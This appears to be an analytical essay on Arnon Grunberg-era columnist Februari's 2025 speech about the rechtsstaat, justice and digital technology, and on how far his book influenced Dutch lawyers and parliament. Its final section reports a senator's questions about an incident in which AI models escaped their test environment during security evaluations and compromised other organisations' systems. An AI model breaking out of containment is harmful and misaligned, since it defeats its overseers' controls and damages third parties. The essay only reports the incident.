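Februari gave the speech on 9 September 2025 to open the Week van de Rechtsstaat, and the Council of State published it. He began with Szalay's reading of Hamlet as a hero who shrinks from violence. In this reading, Shakespeare put a doubter on stage just as a military society was giving way to one run by people who could think and write. Februari ties the rise of the rechtsstaat to this type of person, who weighs things before acting. He warned that power could shift again, either back to strong men or to people who calculate, and he wanted to talk about the second group.

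Most commentators blame the decline of the rechtsstaat on Trump, China, Russia or the radical right. Februari agreed with them, but he also wanted to know why law and careful weighing were themselves losing authority. He tentatively answered that digital technology is pushing aside an older, human way of thinking, because it automates the law and also reading, writing, judging and making difficult decisions.

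To make this case he separated democracy from the rechtsstaat, which people often use interchangeably. Democracy concerns the will and power of the people, while the rechtsstaat stands for reasonableness, caution and rules that protect an individual against that will. As a columnist he receives many learned plans for new electoral systems, citizens' assemblies and referendums, but far less about law. He argued that if people discuss only influence and power, everything becomes a matter of power and will. He mentioned a German court ruling from that August, which by his account required the government to give asylum to two thousand Afghans. A journalist at *de Volkskrant* had commented that more and more citizens see the rechtsstaat as an obstacle to what "the people" want.

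Februari conceded that these citizens have a point if law is only a package of rules. He said that people who can read and write have kept producing more rules until the country was paralysed by Hamlet-like indecision, and that strong characters then turn up with chainsaws to cut the rules back in the people's name. He counted the word "efficiency" in party manifestos as one of the chainsaws. He therefore wants people to understand the rechtsstaat as a society in which justice prevails, and says that neither laws nor computer code can pin justice down. This is a change of emphasis from the book, in which he mostly wants to save readable laws.

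The separation is hard to square with the book's remedy. Februari lists "talking with citizens, listening to citizens" among the plans he is tired of. Yet a citizens' assembly is much like a chaired version of the embodied conversation that Graafland found in the book. Februari could reply that the assemblies are meant to give citizens power, while his conversation is meant to find out what is reasonable. But people who settle norms for everyone are exercising power. He also gives the people a role again at the end of the speech, when he says that justice is the work of a moral community, which he calls a *demos*. The distinction explains well why a majority should not simply overrule a court, but it explains less well where norms come from.

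### The victory of the quants

A week before the speech, the American statistician Nate Silver had told NRC that the "quants", people who work with numbers, had won. He was talking about campaigns, in which analysts use demographic data to calculate what voters want. As Februari retold it, many highly educated people try to steer a Democratic president, who therefore becomes as indecisive as Hamlet. The technology investor Peter Thiel preferred Trump, who is more open to calculations about the electorate and the simple conclusions that follow from them.

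Silver also thought that technology companies might soon govern the United States in practice. Februari added that they partly do so already, since they own the digital infrastructure, set the limits of free speech, and in effect make and enforce legal rules for citizens. This claim is weaker and easier to believe than the book's claim that the old government has been replaced. It also means that some of the old institutions remain and could do what de Vries was asking for. But Februari did not say that he had changed his mind, and he proposed nothing for those institutions to do.

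He uses "calculating" rather loosely here. A campaign analyst's model and a program that refuses someone an allowance both run on data, but a politician can ignore the analyst, so Silver's quants are weak evidence that machines are taking over the weighing of decisions. The list of what companies already control is better evidence.

### Can engineers build justice in?

Students sometimes ask Februari whether engineers could put justice into the systems "by design". They wonder whether calculating is really so different from reading and writing, and whether it might even be better than human judgement. He answers that it cannot be done, and his argument has three premises:

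- Law is more than rules. Anyone who digitises it has to leave out whatever does not follow fixed rules, which in his view is most of it.
- Justice arises between people.
- Machines are not members of the moral community, because they do not care how we are doing.

He concludes that machines can make decisions but cannot make just ones, and that if the quants automate the democratic rechtsstaat anyway, the result will no longer be our democratic rechtsstaat.

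Few lawyers would dispute that law is more than rules, and Hildebrandt's defence of ambiguity supports Februari here. Even specialists in translating law into software can agree. In *Regels voor een digitale rechtsstaat*, Van Doesburg and Timmer (2024) described for parliament how methods for turning legislation into rules for carrying it out have developed. People can use such methods for child benefit without believing that law is only rules.

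An opponent would instead attack what Februari infers from this premise. Every computer follows an algorithm, but the algorithm need not be a legal rule. A language model, trained on enormous amounts of text, can give several readings of a vague clause and argue for each. Its arguments may be bad, but not because a programmer removed the vagueness. The premise is therefore a strong objection to an old-fashioned benefits system but a much weaker one to the artificial intelligence Februari was warning about in 2025.

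The claim that justice arises between people is the most open to dispute. Six months before the speech, and not in reply to Februari, Jaspers (2025) wrote in *Rechtspraak*, on the opinion site Wynia's Week, that he would rather have artificial intelligence than the arbitrary tailoring of human judges. He accepted that a proposal to let computers pass sentence would now meet massive resistance, but he attributed some of the computers' bad reputation to ignorance. His preference makes sense if justice lies in the outcome, so that similar cases end in similar sentences whether a person or a computer decides them. A burglar who gets twice as long in prison as another who did the same thing, because of the judge he happened to come before, would find little consolation in the idea that justice arises between people.

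Februari's phrase is also ambiguous. If it means that people must work out together what is just, a machine may still apply what they decide, as when parliament debates child benefit and a computer calculates the amounts. To rule out justice by design, Februari needs the stronger meaning, that each decision about a person must come from another person, but in the speech he asserts this without arguing for it. Hildebrandt's view that applying a rule is a judge's job would support him on difficult cases and appeals, but hardly on calculating monthly child benefit.

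The premise about the moral community comes from the book. The constitutional lawyer Frank van Ommeren (2024), in *Recht zonder ziel* ("Law without a soul"), reports that Februari asks there whether people can form a legal community with non-human beings, and clearly answers no. An opponent could accept this and still object that a statute book does not care how we are doing either, yet courts rely on it every day because people read it and answer for how they apply it. A machine's indifference is therefore a decisive objection only where the machine's output becomes the decision without a person judging it first.

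Februari comes close to admitting this limit when he says that something of our humanity disappears once calculation runs the state *completely*. But few people propose such a state. Governments mostly buy systems that do part of the work, and Februari has not yet answered the students' question about how much justice engineers can build into those systems.

### Invitations and citations

The invitation to open a week about the rechtsstaat with this speech is only weak evidence against Februari's complaint in it. The invitation suggests that the organisers were interested in what technology does to the state, but their audience presumably cared about the subject already, and he was complaining about election campaigns, manifestos and lists of candidates.

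The invitation is also hard to attribute to *Doe zelf normaal*, because Februari was already a prize-winning novelist who had gone to court over SyRI, and official bodies had known his views on law and data for years. In 2020 the Council for Public Administration (ROB) published his paper on how data technology changes the character of law. Van Ommeren's footnotes show that Februari was already writing about a farewell to law in that paper. De Balie's 2023 debate is even weaker evidence of the book's effect on readers, since COHUBICOL announced the debate before the book came out.

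De Vries's review shows that someone at D66's think tank took an interest in the book, though it appeared towards the back of an issue of Idee (2023) largely about work. Nothing suggests that the party adopted any of Februari's ideas. The party may even have influenced Februari instead. Van Ommeren mentions that Februari signed a Dutch petition calling on politicians to take control of AI. This is apparently the petition described in Security Management's *Petitie Nederland moet voortouw nemen in EU bij regulering AI*. Kees Verhoeven started that petition with Mark Thiessen, a former campaign strategist for the liberal party VVD. They wanted European rules before the end of the year and wanted every ministry to map where AI would have a fundamental influence.

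If it is the same petition, Februari asked the old government to control technology in the same year that he wrote in his book that this government had been replaced. He may have signed without believing that the petition would be enough, but signing it places him closer to Verhoeven in practice than de Vries's comparison of their books suggests.

Van Ommeren's article is the best evidence that the book influenced anyone's thinking. He is a professor at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam and chairs the Dutch association for legislation, and the article began as his address to its annual meeting in 2023. He asked who "by now doesn't know" Februari's recent little book, and discussed it beside Hildebrandt's *Smart Technologies and the End(s) of Law* (2015). He noted with interest that Februari calls Hildebrandt the author who is "always right". He calls Februari and Hildebrandt's outlook doom-thinking,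 but believes there is every reason to pay attention to it.

Van Ommeren then connects the book to the ROB's earlier work, which named three trials that digitalisation brings for the democratic rechtsstaat: disinformation, the disintegration of society into separate worlds, and despotism. He places Februari's concern under despotism, which he explains as the danger that law shrinks to the exercise of power on the basis of data, without any real norm behind it. He also takes from the book the idea of a legal community, in which human beings deliberate about what is good and so make rules for themselves. He observes that lawyers now talk about public bodies, citizens and voters, but hardly ever about the community they form. To recover the idea, he goes back to Johan Rudolph Thorbecke, the nineteenth-century founder of the Dutch system of government, who saw the modern state as a community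 of citizens governing itself.

The article gives the book more than a passing citation, and lawyers concerned with legislation are a good audience for it. But its writer sits on the council that had published Februari's paper in 2020, so the book's influence may not have spread far. No other legal publication found so far relies on the book as much. Others have raised the same worry independently of Februari. In the inaugural lecture *Digitaal disciplineren anno 2026*, Lokin (2026) quoted Zouridis on whether processes that elected bodies barely influence have begun to steer politics unnoticed, and called the question more topical than when he raised it.

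Prizes and translations so far provide no evidence of the book's influence. The KNAW says that Februari's texts on new technologies contribute to public debate, but he is one of its members, and it connects none of the prizes it lists with this book. The Letterenfonds names a literary agent for the translation rights but does not mention a translation.

### Parliament

Februari predicted in the speech that there would soon be nobody in the House of Representatives who had ever thought about the digital future of the rechtsstaat. Parliament had looked at the subject that year. *Digitale rechtsstaat* (2025), a paper the House produced in June, reports that experts wrote factsheets for its members and were invited to explain them at a briefing on 11 February. The experts included Johan Wolswinkel, the scholar who had argued for a right to algorithmic decisions. Februari was talking about the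 next parliament, but he made the subject sound more neglected than it was. The committee behind the factsheets, however, wanted to know how the government carries out laws digitally, which is a narrower question than who governs when companies own the infrastructure.

Better support for his complaint came in 2026 from Laurens Dassen, a member of parliament for the pro-European party Volt. His *Initiatiefnota van het lid Dassen over kunstmatige intelligentie* called the public debate about AI inadequate and offered a count of motions as evidence. Members submitted their first three motions on AI in 2022, out of a record 5,010 that year. Since then they have submitted an average of about 25 a year, little more than half a per cent of the total, compared with 916 motions on asylum over the same period. Only eight of the AI motions asked for regulation. Counting motions is a crude measure because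 it leaves out committee work such as the 2025 briefing, but it does show what politicians choose to fight about in public.

Dassen could have got all of this from sources other than Februari. He takes his figures from parliament's own information service, and on the difficulty of defining AI he cites Passchier, a source Februari also used. He proposes the kind of institutional measures that reviewers found lacking in the book, including a seat for government and citizens on the boards of the largest technology companies and criminal liability for breaking AI rules.

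When Senator Peter Nicolaï of the Party for the Animals questioned five members of the government about autonomous AI agents in September 2026, the sources he listed at the start did not include Februari's book. Nicolaï (2026), in *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer*, was responding to an incident in which OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment during security evaluations and compromised other organisations' systems. He relied on OpenAI's report, an investigation by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, five NRC articles and a threat analysis by the Dutch security services. No mention of Februari has turned up in other parliamentary papers either, although the full debates may contain one.

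Like Februari, Nicolaï has noticed that the law is written on the assumption that there is a person behind an act. Under a draft law, the intelligence service AIVD is to investigate people and organisations whose aims or activities make them a danger to the state. Nicolaï asks whom the service would investigate if an AI system did damage that nobody had intended: the company, its directors, its developers or the system itself. But he still looks to the state to stop such a system, since he wants to know which authorities may do so and under which legal provisions.
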